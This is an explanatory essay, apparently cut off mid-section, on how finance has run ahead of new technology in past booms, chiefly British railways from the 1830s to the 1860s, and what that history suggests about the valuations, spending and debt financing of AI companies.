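# When financial markets run ahead of new technology: past booms and what they predict about AI companies

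## What it means for finance to run ahead of technology

Finance runs ahead of a technology when investors pay for its future earnings and companies build for its future customers well before either arrives. This happened with British railways in the 1830s and 1840s, electricity and radio in 1920s America, and telecom networks and internet companies in the late 1990s. All of these technologies became very important, but many of their investors still lost money. Economists, central bankers and investors now argue about whether AI companies are on the same course. They often misunderstand each other because "bubble" can mean several different things.

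A share is a small piece of ownership in a company that gives its holder a claim on whatever profit remains after the company has paid everyone else. A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The company must pay interest on it and repay it on a set date, however business goes. A company's market value is its share price times its number of shares, so a company with a billion shares at $50 has a market value of $50 billion. Investors need not have put that much into the company, because the figure is based on the price of the last few shares traded. It can drop by a fifth in a week even if the company's operations don't change. Capital expenditure, by contrast, is money spent on things that last for years, such as track, cable or data centers. Amazon alone planned $200 billion of it for 2026, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*.

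### Three gaps

The *price gap* is the difference between the price of shares and their fundamental value, which is what an asset's future cash payments are worth today after discounting for time and risk. A "bubble" usually means a wide price gap that lasts because buyers hope to resell at a higher price.

The *construction gap* is the difference between the capacity that companies have built and the demand from customers who will pay for it. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) treats this as a separate kind of bubble in the real economy, in which entrepreneurs race to be first with a network and together build far more than anyone needs for the time being. This can happen even when companies act sensibly, because capacity takes time to build. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that building or reserving a data center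 takes a year or two, so an AI company has to choose its computing capacity before it knows the demand. A company that guesses too low makes a profit but has little capacity left for research, while one that guesses too high has plenty for research but makes a loss. On this account, an AI company's profit in any one year depends partly on how well it guessed demand.

The *financing gap* is the difference between the debts behind a boom and the debts that investors can see, or could repay if things went badly. Some financial innovations widen it by multiplying borrowing. The financial journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin explains in CBS News' *Andrew Ross Sorkin on worrying similarities* that people of modest means in the 1920s could buy shares by putting down 10% of the price and borrowing the rest. A 10% fall in the price wiped out everything they had put in.

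Other innovations move the debt out of view. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, describes a current example. A technology company and its partners set up a separate legal entity to buy or build a data center. The partners supply most of the entity's equity, and private lenders supply the debt. The technology company keeps a minority stake, signs a long lease and may add guarantees. Its rent pays the interest, but most of the debt stays out of its own accounts. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing". Other AI borrowing is publicly visible, whether or not it is wise. The Bank of England expects the biggest data-center companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the previous year's total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI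 Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

Evidence for one gap is not evidence for another, because each can occur alone. A government can overbuild a railway that has no shares, and shares can double on a rumor before anyone lays track. But the gaps tend to open together, because high share prices make it cheap to raise money, managers spend the money on capacity, and the extra capacity reduces the profits that were supposed to justify the prices. Arif and Sul (2023), in *Does Accounting Information Identify Bubbles for Fama?*, found a pattern consistent with this in 240 cases, from 49 countries, in which an industry's shares had at least doubled within two years. In the tenth of cases where companies had been adding to their operating assets most heavily, shares lost 3.8% on average over the next two years. In the bottom tenth, they gained 16.0%.

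The price gap is the hardest of the three to measure. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) tried to measure it by comparing private lenders with shareholders. The lenders were charging AI-related companies about 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, against 6.1 points for other borrowers, so they seemed to regard AI as an ordinary risk. Shareholders were paying prices that only extraordinary profits could justify. Aldasoro and colleagues concluded that either the lenders were underestimating the risk or the shareholders were overestimating the profits. That doesn't quite follow, because a company can have both an ordinary risk of default and an unusual chance of huge profits. A lender gets back at most the loan and the interest, so it has no reason to care whether the borrower does well or spectacularly well.

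### What a delay costs

Fundamental value rests on one piece of arithmetic. If an investor could earn 10% a year elsewhere at similar risk, then $110 due in a year is worth $100 today. For a whole series of payments, where C₁ is the payment after one year, C₂ the payment after two, and r the yearly discount rate:

Present value = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Take a company that investors expect to pay out $10 million a year forever, starting next year. At a 10% discount rate the series adds up to $100 million. Now suppose that the technology works, the customers come, and every payment turns out to be exactly the size that investors expected, but five years late. Each payment is then worth less by a factor of 1.1⁵, or 1.61, and the company is worth $62 million. **Investors were right about everything except the date, and 38% of the value is gone.**

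The loss depends on the length of the delay and on the discount rate, which is higher for riskier companies:

| Delay | Value lost at 5% | Value lost at 10% | Value lost at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 9% | 13% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% | 24% |
| 5 years | 22% | 38% | 50% |

How much a delay hurts buyers depends on how they financed the purchase and whether they can wait. Someone who bought the whole company for $100 million in cash and can wait still earns about 7% a year instead of 10%. Someone who has to sell when news of the delay comes out loses 38%. A buyer who borrowed half of the $100 million sees a $50 million stake shrink to $12 million, a loss of 76%, and owes five years of interest with no income to pay it from. The financing gap can therefore bankrupt an investor even when the technology eventually succeeds.

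Amodei made the same calculation about his own company. He thought AI systems equal to "a country of geniuses" could arrive within one to two years, and that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after that, or possibly as many as five. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold annually. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion. But if Anthropic ordered $1 trillion a year of computing on that assumption and revenue reached only $800 billion, Amodei told Patel, nothing could save the company. He had a reason to stress the danger, because he was explaining why Anthropic spends less than some rivals, but the arithmetic holds regardless of his motive.

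The formula also shows why sensible people can disagree about a company's price. If the $10 million grows by 5% a year forever, the company is worth $200 million, but at 7% growth it is worth $333 million. Nobody can observe the next fifty years of growth, so fundamental value is always an estimate, and so is any claim that a price exceeds it.

### Progress, adoption and profit

Technological progress is measured improvement in what a technology can do or what it costs. Adoption is how many people use it, how much they use it, and whether they pay for it. Profit is what the sellers have left after their costs. A forecast of share prices has to consider all three, and a record score on a technical test is evidence only of progress.

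EconoFact describes two bad endings that look alike on a share-price chart. In "dashed expectations", the technology does little for productivity or profits for years, usually because people need time to develop the skills and products that make use of it. Sometimes a newer technology overtakes it first, as railways overtook canals. In a "profitability bust", the economic gains are real but the companies that paid for the technology can't turn enough of them into profit. The rest of the economy may do very well in that case, and so may companies that merely use the technology. In the popular version of the British railway boom, as Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, retells it, some investors lost their shirts, but in the end the country had railways. That is some comfort to a passenger. (The historians of bubbles whom Harford consulted were less cheerful about it.)

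Competition is the main reason that gains slip away from the companies that create them. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, gives a simple model of how this works. Suppose a product costs $100 to make and competition keeps its price at $100. An innovator finds a way to make it for $60. If the innovator can keep a fraction α of the saving, the new price is:

$60 + α × ($100 − $60)

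Nordhaus estimated that α, the share of the gain an innovator initially keeps, was about 7% for American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. In the example, the price would then fall from $100 to $62.80, so customers would save $37.20 and the innovator would make an extra $2.80 per item. Because rivals copy the method and patents expire, Nordhaus assumed that this extra profit shrinks by about 20% a year. Over the whole life of an innovation, the innovator ends up with around 2.2% of the total gain, with other estimates running from 1.3% to 3.3%.

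The 2.2% figure counts only profit above the normal return on investment, so it doesn't mean that investors in new technology earn next to nothing. It is also an average over very different industries, so it can't be used as a forecast for any particular one, including AI. Drug companies with strong patents keep a large part of the value of what they invent, while farmers have seen their productivity rise greatly without growing especially rich.

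In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) asked what could justify the rise in the value of computer, software and communications companies between 1995 and 2000. If those companies could keep most of the gains from very fast productivity growth, their value should have risen by about $5.8 trillion, which is close to what happened. (The text of the paper puts the share they would have to keep at 90% and a footnote puts it at half, but both are far above anything in the historical data.) If they could keep 7%, the justified increase was about $410 billion. Three of the main industries lost a combined $8 billion in 2000, at the height of the boom. Technical progress was very fast, but good ideas were easy to copy, and information costs almost nothing to reproduce once someone has produced it. Nordhaus blamed the 1990s share bubble on the alchemist fallacy, which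 overlooks that an alchemist who can make gold stays rich only until the neighbors learn how.

Amodei thinks AI's producers will fare better. He expects three or four leading companies, as in cloud computing, because entering the market takes so much money and expertise. He thinks new entrants would push margins down, but not to zero, and that the models differ enough that customers won't just pick the cheapest. Patel objected that a lab earns good margins only while its model is ahead, and that few things spread faster than new methods in AI research. They disagree about how large α is and how quickly it decays, and neither had measurements of these.

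### Can anyone identify a bubble beforehand?

Economists don't agree on what it means for finance to run ahead of technology, or even on what a bubble is. Sohn and Sornette write of a "zoo" of definitions, few of them rigorous. The strictest comes from Eugene Fama, who is best known for arguing that market prices already reflect the available information. His Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013), defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". By this definition, a steep rise followed by a collapse counts as a bubble only if someone could have predicted the collapse, and Fama doubts that anyone reliably can. CIO's *You Can’t Spot a Bubble, So Don’t Even Try, Says Eugene Fama* recounts a story he likes to tell about a group of Stanford professors who picked out the bubbles in a set of price charts and then learned that the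 data were random.

Robert Shiller, who shared the Nobel prize with Fama that year, defines a bubble by its cause. *Speculative Asset Prices* (Shiller 2014) describes it as a situation in which news of rising prices excites investors, and the excitement spreads from person to person along with stories that seem to justify the prices. People can recognize such a bubble while it is happening without knowing when it will end. Shiller drew attention to high American share prices in December 1996, but they doubled before they fell.

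Other views fall in between. Some economists explain very high valuations as a reasonable response to uncertainty about a new technology. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) responds to Fama with statistical evidence that steep price rises make a crash more likely, even though they don't predict low returns on average.

### What makes a forecast testable

Fama asked about bubbles, "What's the testable proposition?" The question is worth asking of any forecast, including an optimist's. A testable forecast specifies a quantity, a threshold, a date and a probability. An example is "There is a 40% chance that this index of chip shares will fall by at least 40% within two years." The right quantity depends on which gap the forecaster has in mind. A share index can measure the price gap, and defaults can measure the financing gap. The construction gap requires a measure such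 as the portion of data-center capacity that paying customers use.

Most public statements fall short of a testable forecast. In October 2025 Sorkin said on American television that a crash was certain but that he couldn't say when it would come or how deep it would be (Baio, 2025), so no future share price could prove him wrong. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned in November 2026 that investors may be paying for gains that arrive late or never, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity*. His warning isn't a forecast either, but it is sound, and the table above shows what a late arrival would cost.

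Others come closer. NDTV's *Uncertainty Around Tech, AI Stocks Remain High Globally In 2026* (2026) reports that the World Economic Forum asked chief economists about American AI shares in 2026, and 52% expected a fall while at least 40% expected a rise. This forecast has a date and a direction, but 52% is the share of economists who expected a fall, and we can infer little from it about how likely any of them thought a fall was. Amodei told Patel that he found it hard to see how there wouldn't be trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030, apparently meaning the whole industry's. He gave a quantity, a rough threshold and a date, and left out only the probability.

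A single forecast is hard to judge, even if it is complete. If someone gives a crash a 40% chance and no crash comes, that doesn't prove them wrong. Telling skill from luck takes many forecasts, and large technology booms are rare. Fama said he would be convinced if Shiller could predict the next ten bubbles, and Shiller replied, according to WABE's *What's A Bubble?*, that he probably could if he lived long enough.

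## British railways in the 1830s and 1840s

Britain had two railway booms in ten years. The first peaked in 1836, and its shareholders did fairly well after several bad years. The second, known as the Railway Mania, peaked in 1845, and railway shares then lost more than half their market value. Because the technology and the country were the same both times, comparing the two booms offers a rare chance to see what else affected how shareholders fared.

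Both booms grew out of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, a 30-mile line that opened in September 1830. Its promoters expected about half of the stagecoach passengers between the two cities to switch to it. Nearly all of them did, along with many people who had never taken the coach. A competing canal cut its prices and kept much of the freight, but the passengers made the railway profitable from the start.

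### The boom that paid

Parliament authorized 201 miles of new railway in 1835, 956 in 1836 and 544 in 1837. In *This time is different* (2010), the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimates that at the height of the excitement investors committed to spend over 8% of Britain's GDP. Construction then cost about twice what the engineers had estimated. By the end of 1843 investors had put in around £70 million, when GDP was about £500 million a year.

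They did this on very little evidence. The London and Birmingham Railway, at 111 miles, was almost four times as long as the Liverpool and Manchester, and it didn't open fully until 1838, after Parliament had approved most of the other lines. The philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill wrote in 1836 that it seemed absurd to suppose that the Great Western and the London and Southampton could both pay. Early in 1837 another leading economist, John Ramsay McCulloch, doubted that half of the projects would pay a decent dividend any time soon, unless someone found a cheaper way to build them. Nobody found a cheaper way, but by 1843 almost all of the lines were paying a decent dividend, including the two Mill had named.

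Roughly accurate revenue forecasts saved them. Specialists called traffic takers counted the people and goods already moving by road and canal, then raised the passenger numbers to allow for growth. In 1838 they forecast £82,600 a year in passenger revenue for the Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway, and in 1844–45 it took in £82,300. Their goods forecast was less accurate, at £41,600 against an actual £35,100. The accuracy was partly luck, because several wrong assumptions cancelled out. For example, the traffic takers and the investors thought most people would travel from one end of a line to the other, but much of the traffic came from the stations in between.

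Shareholders waited a long time to find this out. Share prices fell in the panic of 1837, and most of the construction spending came afterwards, during depressions and periods of high interest rates. In January 1840 the main lines, excluding the three best, had a market value of £14.9 million, although shareholders had put in £18 million. A Bristol and Exeter share on which the holder had paid £40 was worth £15.

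The London and Southampton, later renamed the London and South Western, did better than most railways. By June 1835, shareholders had paid £10 towards each £50 share, and the shares traded at £5.50. The company kept asking them for more money and offering new shares to cover its cost overruns. An owner of one original share who took up every offer had invested £95.50 by the end of 1843 and held shares worth £172. The dividend for late 1844 was equivalent to 9.7% a year on the money invested, when government bonds paid 3%.

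By the fall of 1845, one observer was calling the lines of the 1830s "triumphant successes". Odlyzko thinks this is an overstatement, and cites a modern estimate that railways earned about 5% on their shareholders' capital in 1844, when investors would accept roughly 4% at the least on shares. The praise also came when the next boom had already pushed these shares close to their highest prices of the decade. The railways were also the exception in the boom of the mid-1830s. Most of the joint-stock banks that British investors backed in those years failed, and several American states refused to repay what they had borrowed.

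### How a line raised its money

*Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) describes how new railways were launched. Promoters formed a provisional committee, published a prospectus in the newspapers and invited people to apply for shares. Successful applicants paid a deposit, normally 10% of the share's face value in 1845, and received scrip, a certificate entitling its holder to shares if the line went ahead. The promoters had until November 30 to submit their plans to Parliament, along with a contract in which subscribers agreed to provide three-quarters of the capital. They needed Parliament's approval because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. A parliamentary committee heard objections from landowners and rival railways, and it could reject a scheme over errors in the drawings.

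If Parliament passed the line's Act, the company began to make "calls" for the other 90%. On a £50 share these were typically £3 or £5 every few months until the shareholder had paid in full. Anyone who didn't pay risked being sued or losing their shares.

People traded scrip long before the calls came, although the law didn't allow it. The price of a partly paid share followed a simple rule:

Price of partly paid share ≈ value of the finished share − present value of the calls still to come

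A subscriber who has paid £5 towards a £50 share still owes £45. Ignoring interest, if buyers think the finished share will be worth £55, the part-paid share is worth £10, so a 10% rise over the full £50 price doubles the subscriber's money. If they think it will be worth £45, the part-paid share is worth nothing. At £40, the owner would have to pay someone £5 to take it, and in the slump after the first boom some owners did pay buyers to take their shares. In 1845 one investment guide told readers to expect a 100% gain on the first day of trading. Campbell and Turner found that most of the profit on new lines did come on that first day, so it went to people who had obtained shares from the promoters rather than to those who bought in the market.

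Deposits on railway shares worked like the 10% down payments of 1920s America, except that shareholders owed the rest to the railway company, over several years, on dates the company chose. In 1845 *The Economist* counted £692 million of share capital in the schemes of 1844–45, on which investors had paid only £78 million in deposits. If Parliament had approved every scheme, investors would have owed the remaining £614 million, which was more than Britain's GDP that year of about £537 million.

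### The mania and the calls

The second boom began with good harvests, low interest rates and real growth in traffic. On the ten largest lines, passenger receipts rose 41% between 1843 and 1846. Parliament authorized 805 miles of railway in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and a record 4,538 in 1846, but only eight in 1850. Companies built about half of the approved mileage, which was enough to triple the network. The figures below come from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), except the share of GDP, which is calculated from them.

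| Year | Miles open | Railway investment | Share of GDP | Revenue | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 2,044 | £4.8m | 1.0% | £4.5m | £2,202 |
| 1845 | 2,441 | £13.1m | 2.4% | £6.1m | £2,499 |
| 1846 | 3,036 | £30.0m | 5.2% | £7.5m | £2,470 |
| 1847 | 3,945 | £43.9m | 7.3% | £8.4m | £2,129 |
| 1848 | 5,345 | £33.1m | 5.7% | £9.8m | £1,833 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £13.1m | 2.5% | £12.7m | £1,918 |
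| 1852 | 7,336 | £9.7m | 1.7% | £15.0m | £2,045 |

Share prices peaked in August 1845, but spending on construction peaked in 1847, at more than twice what Britain spent on its armed forces. Shareholders therefore faced the heaviest calls after prices had started falling. The potato blight and a bad harvest hit in the fall of 1845, followed by the financial crisis of 1847. People who couldn't pay a call from savings had to sell something, and because so many of them held railway shares, the selling probably pushed prices down further. Companies kept building because they had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it and earning nothing.

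Published figures for the fall in share prices differ because the indexes cover different companies and dates. *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell 2012) tracks only lines already running in 1843, most of which originated in the first boom. Campbell and Turner also include the new lines. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko 2012) uses an older index compiled by the economic historians Gayer, Rostow and Schwartz.

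| Index | Peak | Later level | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All railways (Campbell and Turner) | 1,984 on August 8, 1845 | 673 on April 19, 1850 | 66% |
| Gayer, Rostow and Schwartz (Odlyzko) | 167.9 in summer 1845 | 60.5 at end of 1849 | 64% |
| Established railways (Campbell) | 1,717 on August 8, 1845 | 734 at end of 1850 | 57% |
| Established railways with dividends (Campbell) | 1,898 in August 1845 | 1,067 at end of 1850 | 44% |

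An investor who bought shares in the established railways in January 1843, when Campbell's indexes begin, and held them for eight years earned about 7% in total, including dividends. A sample of other large companies returned 57% over the same period.

Railway share prices fell slowly. Shares in the established lines dropped 18% by the end of November 1845, steadied in 1846, and then sank for three more years. A test for a 40% fall within two years of the peak could easily miss this decline, even though it was one of the worst losses British shareholders had ever had. At the end of 1849, the novelist Charlotte Brontë wrote in a letter that her York and North Midland shares were down to £20. They had originally cost £50 and had once reached £120, and she doubted that they would pay a dividend.

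### Odlyzko's argument about demand

Odlyzko argues that investors in 1845 could have seen the losses coming with "just ordinary arithmetic" and facts that were already in print. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. In 1845 Britain's railways took in about £6 million from 2,441 miles of line, or £2,500 a mile.
2. Enthusiasts were thinking of a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, and investors hoped for £2,000 to £3,000 a mile. Either 20,000 miles at £3,000 or 30,000 miles at £2,000 gives £60 million a year, which is Odlyzko's estimate of what investors were implicitly expecting by 1850 or 1852.
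3. That was more than a tenth of GDP, and about as much as everyone in the country paid in national taxes. Nobody published GDP in 1845, though a few private estimates were close to the truth. But the tax figures came out every quarter, and most people thought that taxes were already almost unbearable.
4. The money couldn't come from what people were already spending on horse transport, because railways had increased the demand for horses. (People needed them to get to the station.) It had to come from new business, within about six years, in an economy that was growing slowly.
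5. The traffic takers' forecasts for individual lines couldn't all be right. Each could look reasonable alone, but anyone who applied the method to all of the proposed lines at once would have got an impossible total.

Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million. Promoters had typically promised that a mile of railway would cost £20,000 and bring in £2,000 a year, or 10% before running costs. New lines actually cost £30,000 to £40,000 a mile and mostly brought in £1,000 to £1,500, or between 2.5% and 5%. After paying for coal, crews and repairs, many of them must have earned less than a government bond. An 1849 inquiry into the York and North Midland found that the parts of its network that Parliament had authorized before the mania earned 7%. The parts authorized in 1845 earned 0.6%, and those authorized in 1846 earned less than 0.1%.

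The second step is the weakest, because Odlyzko inferred the £60 million from what promoters and investors were saying about individual lines and the size of the network. Few people at the time seem to have added it up. People could invest in one line without believing in all the others, as long as they expected that line to get its Act and its competitors not to.

The argument is also much stronger against people who subscribed to new lines in October 1845 than against people who held shares in old ones in July. When share prices peaked in August 1845, Parliament had authorized about 3,600 miles since the start of 1843, on top of roughly 2,000 already open. At £2,500 a mile, those lines together needed about £14 million a year, and the railways did earn that much in 1851, although from a somewhat larger network. The required revenue became impossible only with the flood of proposals that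 fall.

The enthusiasts were right about how big British railways would eventually become. Their main mistake was expecting that growth about half a century too early. The network was earning £109 million a year by 1905 and reached about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s.

### Why nobody listened to the skeptics

The mania had powerful opponents. *The Economist*, then a new weekly, warned in April 1845 that so much railway building would draw capital away from other uses and damage the economy. In July *The Times*, the country's most influential newspaper, asked where all the money would come from. James Morrison, a Member of Parliament who had made an enormous fortune in trade, also opposed the mania. Share prices kept rising for weeks after the warning in *The Times*, and promoters launched new companies even faster.

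Odlyzko thinks the warnings may even have encouraged people to buy. All three critics worried about the pace of construction and its effect on the rest of the economy, but none denied that the new lines would make good profits. Morrison had been saying since the 1830s that railways would be monopolies and earn far too much, which might alarm legislators but gave investors a reason to buy. Railway supporters answered the worry about capital by arguing that Britain had spent more than £100 million in a single year on fighting Napoleon, when it was poorer, so it could afford to spend as much on something useful.

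The first boom had also discredited skepticism, because sensible people had predicted failure in the 1830s and been wrong. Mill himself seems to have changed his mind, since in the 1840s he was the first subscriber to a project that one railway paper thought fit only for lunatics. Investors also remembered the traffic takers' record as even better than it was. The railways' publicity compared passenger numbers, which had grown severalfold, instead of revenues, so many people concluded that lines usually earned much more than forecast.

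Much of what investors read came from the railway press, which had more than two dozen papers by the fall of 1845. When prices fell sharply that October, the *Railway Times* called it a chance to buy valuable shares cheaply. The *Railway Record* had the best reputation of these papers, but it printed as its own work an article that a promoter had written in praise of his own railway. In 1846 its editor sued the promoter for the £12.50 he hadn't paid for the article.

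But dividends were the best argument against the skeptics. The established lines paid 4.4% of face value at the start of 1843 and 7.3% in July 1847, almost two years after share prices had peaked. Investors who judged railways by their twice-yearly dividends had good reason to ignore *The Times*. By the end of 1850, dividends had fallen to 2.9%.

### The case for the investors

Financial historians Gareth Campbell and John Turner of Queen's University Belfast judge the investors less harshly. At the peak in August 1845, shares in established railways paid an average dividend of 3.15% of their price, against 4.26% for other large companies. Under the present-value formula, with the same discount rate for both, that gap is justified if railway dividends grow about 1.1 percentage points a year faster than the others forever. Railway dividends had been growing much faster than that, so these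 prices weren't wildly high, although buyers may have been optimistic.

Campbell (2010), in *Cross-Section of a ‘Bubble’*, tested this more formally and concluded that the mania wasn't a bubble in the economist's sense. The more cautious 2012 version compares about 42 companies in each of 417 weeks, allowing for size and how closely their shares moved with the market, to test whether buyers paid more for a company simply because it was a railway. On current dividends alone, railways looked overpriced in 80 of the weeks. The overpricing disappeared once Campbell allowed for how dividends actually changed over the next two years, but it came back in 41 weeks when the test used six years of changes. Campbell calls this "myopic rationality", because investors seem to have priced the next two years well and missed what came after.

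Campbell says that what followed was hard to predict. That is fair for the potato blight, which Irish newspapers first reported in September 1845, and for the severity of the 1847 crisis. It is less convincing for the overbuilding, because investors could compare Parliament's public approvals with the mileage already open. Campbell also notes that prices fell as the November deadline approached and investors saw how many lines promoters were proposing, which suggests that this information mattered to investors once they looked at it.

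The two sides are also partly talking about different shares. Odlyzko's arithmetic mainly covers the new lines, which Campbell's main test leaves out because they weren't paying dividends yet. Campbell also shows that investors paid less for new lines, relative to the capital invested in them, than for established ones. That discount was sensible but much too small, since on the York and North Midland the new branches earned less than a tenth of what the old network did.

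A second defense concerns who the investors were. Campbell and Turner went through Parliament's lists of subscribers and found that women and clergymen had put up 1.2% of the capital and the working classes about 0.1%, although in the popular story it was clergymen, widows and clerks who lost their savings. Merchants provided 31%, and gentlemen, officers and the nobility another 34%. The richest 1% of subscribers provided almost a third of the money. About a quarter of MPs had subscribed.

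These figures probably make the investors look a little better than they were. The list for the peak year leaves out anyone who subscribed less than £2,000, which was ten times the Brontë family's annual income. Both lists also show only the original subscribers, not people who bought shares later, when most of the easy profit had gone. Campbell and Turner could follow actual shareholders over time only at the Great Western, where more of them lost money than made it. Women and inexperienced investors there were more likely to lose money, and merchants were more likely to make it.

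Still, most of the capital clearly came from people who knew something about business, so inexperienced investors didn't drive the mania. This doesn't much weaken Odlyzko's argument that even people as well informed as Mill and Charles Darwin didn't do the calculations. The mania doesn't look like a swindle by insiders either. Members of the provisional committees provided 18.5% of the capital for the schemes they promoted, and their investments did no better than other people's.

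Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, also tested a theory that share prices can fall without investors having made a mistake. Under this theory, when a new technology spreads through the whole economy, its risks affect everyone, so investors discount its future profits more heavily and its share prices fall. Campbell and Turner found little evidence that this explains what happened to railway shares.

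### George Hudson's accounts

George Hudson, known as the Railway King, was the most powerful man in the industry. The Brontë sisters had put most of a small inheritance into one of his lines. Early in 1849 it came out that he had falsified accounts and stolen from his shareholders. Many histories have blamed the disaster on this sort of fraud, especially on companies that paid dividends out of capital, the money investors had put in for construction.

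In August 1847 Hudson openly recommended to a meeting of the Eastern Counties Railway that the interest on a new class of shares be paid out of capital rather than that half-year's profits, because the new line wasn't yet earning properly. Other companies got a similar effect from the ordinary rules. Odlyzko gives the example of a company that starts with 100 miles of track and is building 200 more. When 250 miles are open, the company counts the revenue from all 250, but it may be paying dividends on the capital for only 150, because shares for a new branch earn no dividend until the whole branch is open. This makes the dividend look excellent until the last section opens.

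This also bears on Campbell's results. According to the modern estimate that Odlyzko cites, the railways' return on all shareholders' capital fell from 5.1% in 1844 to 4.7% in 1845 and kept falling, while dividends rose until 1847. If that estimate is right, investors who correctly predicted two more years of rising dividends were partly predicting how the railways would keep their accounts.

But Odlyzko and Campbell largely agree that the accounts weren't the main cause of the losses. In 1848 the pamphleteer Arthur Smith claimed that railway profits were entirely imaginary and that dividends would stop when new capital did. New capital almost stopped in the early 1850s, and dividends fell but continued. Construction costs didn't fall when shareholders became more vigilant and brought in professional accountants, so theft can't explain much of the overspending. According to Campbell, Hudson's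 misstatements seem to have begun after the mania ended.

### Telling the booms apart

Many of the usual warning signs appeared in both the 1830s and the 1840s, so they did not help distinguish the two booms. In the 1830s, too, promoters lied, construction costs doubled and skeptics accused railways of paying dividends out of capital. Market prices were misleading. Investors valued most lines at less than their cost in January 1840, before the lines became profitable, and valued them most highly in August 1845, just before their fortunes declined.

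An observer in 1835 couldn't have known that the railways would be profitable. Only one sizable line had succeeded, the forecasting method was untested, and the forecasts proved right partly because their errors canceled out. Mill's doubts were reasonable given what he knew. At most, a careful person could have said in the boom's favor that its size didn't rule out success.

By 1845 investors had more evidence for judging new railway schemes. Promoters were promising to build for £20,000 a mile when the existing lines had cost about £35,000. The busiest routes already had railways, so many of the new lines would have to serve thinner traffic or take it from the old ones. *The Economist* had also published its count of the capital in both booms, about £150 million for 1834–37, not all of it for railways, and £692 million for 1844–45. A 5% dividend would take £7.5 million a year on the first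 sum, or about 1.5% of GDP, and £35 million on the second, or more than 6% of GDP and about 60% of tax revenue. The cost of running the trains would be extra.

The calculation is crude, since nobody expected Parliament to approve every scheme, and it cannot show when prices would fall. By the time an investor could see the full list of proposals at the end of November 1845, the market had already fallen 18% from its peak. But the calculation would still have been worth doing, because the established lines lost almost half of their remaining value over the next five years.

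## New ways of paying for railways in Britain and America, 1860–1873

The Railway Mania put British investors off ordinary railway shares for a long time. The average dividend was 1.83% in 1850 and only 3.06% in 1858, about what a government bond paid without the risk. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes Britain in 1860 as a country where everybody wanted railways but nobody wanted to invest in them. Places without a railway feared being left behind, and places that had one wanted more.

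Ten years later the network was 50% longer. Lawyers, builders and financiers had found ways to pay for track without first persuading the public to buy shares. The figures below come from *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024), except the last column, which is calculated from the paper's breakdown of railway capital.

| Year | Miles open | Capital raised | Ordinary shares as a portion of capital |
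|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 6,621 | £240m | 62% |
| 1860 | 10,433 | £348m | 55% |
| 1865 | 13,289 | £456m | 48% |
| 1870 | 15,537 | £523m | 43% |

Odlyzko puts the cost of the boom at about £170 million in that paper and about £200 million in *Bagehot's giant bubble failure* (2024). Both figures are close to 20% of a year's GDP, and companies spent most of the money in four or five years. Spending in the 1840s mania was about the same in pounds, but the economy was smaller then.

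### Share capital without shareholders

Investors still liked railway bonds, because Parliament had made them very safe. A railway could normally borrow only £1 for every £3 of share capital, and only after it had raised half of the share capital. A railway that kept to this rule could lose three-quarters of its value and still repay its lenders in full. Investors also liked preference shares, whose holders receive a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders get anything. Bonds and preference shares paid an average of 4.63% in 1858, and defaults were almost unknown. A promoter who could show £3 of share capital on paper could therefore borrow £1 from cautious investors.

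Promoting a railway with little money became much easier around 1860. In 1858 Parliament stopped asking promoters for a signed list of subscribers and instead required a deposit of 8% of the share capital. Promoters usually borrowed the deposit at high interest, because the lender could lose it if the promoters got into trouble. In 1861 a lawyer named Robert Baxter worked out that the lender could avoid this risk by making the deposit in its own name. A few local people could now take a railway through Parliament with only a couple of thousand pounds of their own at stake, and sell the Act if it passed. Parliament's clerks accepted Baxter's reading of the rules without telling Parliament, and MPs found out by accident in 1864.

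Another lawyer, John Horatio Lloyd, devised a bond that didn't count towards Parliament's limit on railway borrowing. An Act of 1844 had banned railways from raising cash with unsecured notes. A Lloyd's bond was instead a certified promise to pay for particular goods or services, such as a contractor's work on an embankment. The contractor could sell the bond or borrow against it. Directors could issue these bonds without asking shareholders, and *The Times* called the Lloyd's bond "an ingenious implement by which a railway can be made for nothing". The courts upheld the bonds when they paid for real work, but some railways faked purchases to get cash loans.

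The Carmarthen and Cardigan, a 20-mile line in Wales, had permission to raise £393,400 in shares and loans. It raised £248,225 of that and then issued £733,833 in Lloyd's bonds. According to a news report of 1870, the line could have been built for £260,000 at most. Its profit before interest was then about £4,000 a year.

### From the contractor to the bank

In December 1862 a reader of *Herapath's Railway Journal* described how such a line got its money:

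1. A group of landowners, lawyers, engineers and contractors has an Act for a railway but no shareholders.
2. The contractors agree to build it for about twice the usual price, and the company pays them in bonds.
3. The contractors deposit the bonds with a bank, which lends them part of the face value.
4. On paper, the company has now raised more than half of its capital, so it can issue debentures, which are ordinary railway bonds lasting a few years. It gives these to the contractors too, and they take them to the bank for another loan.
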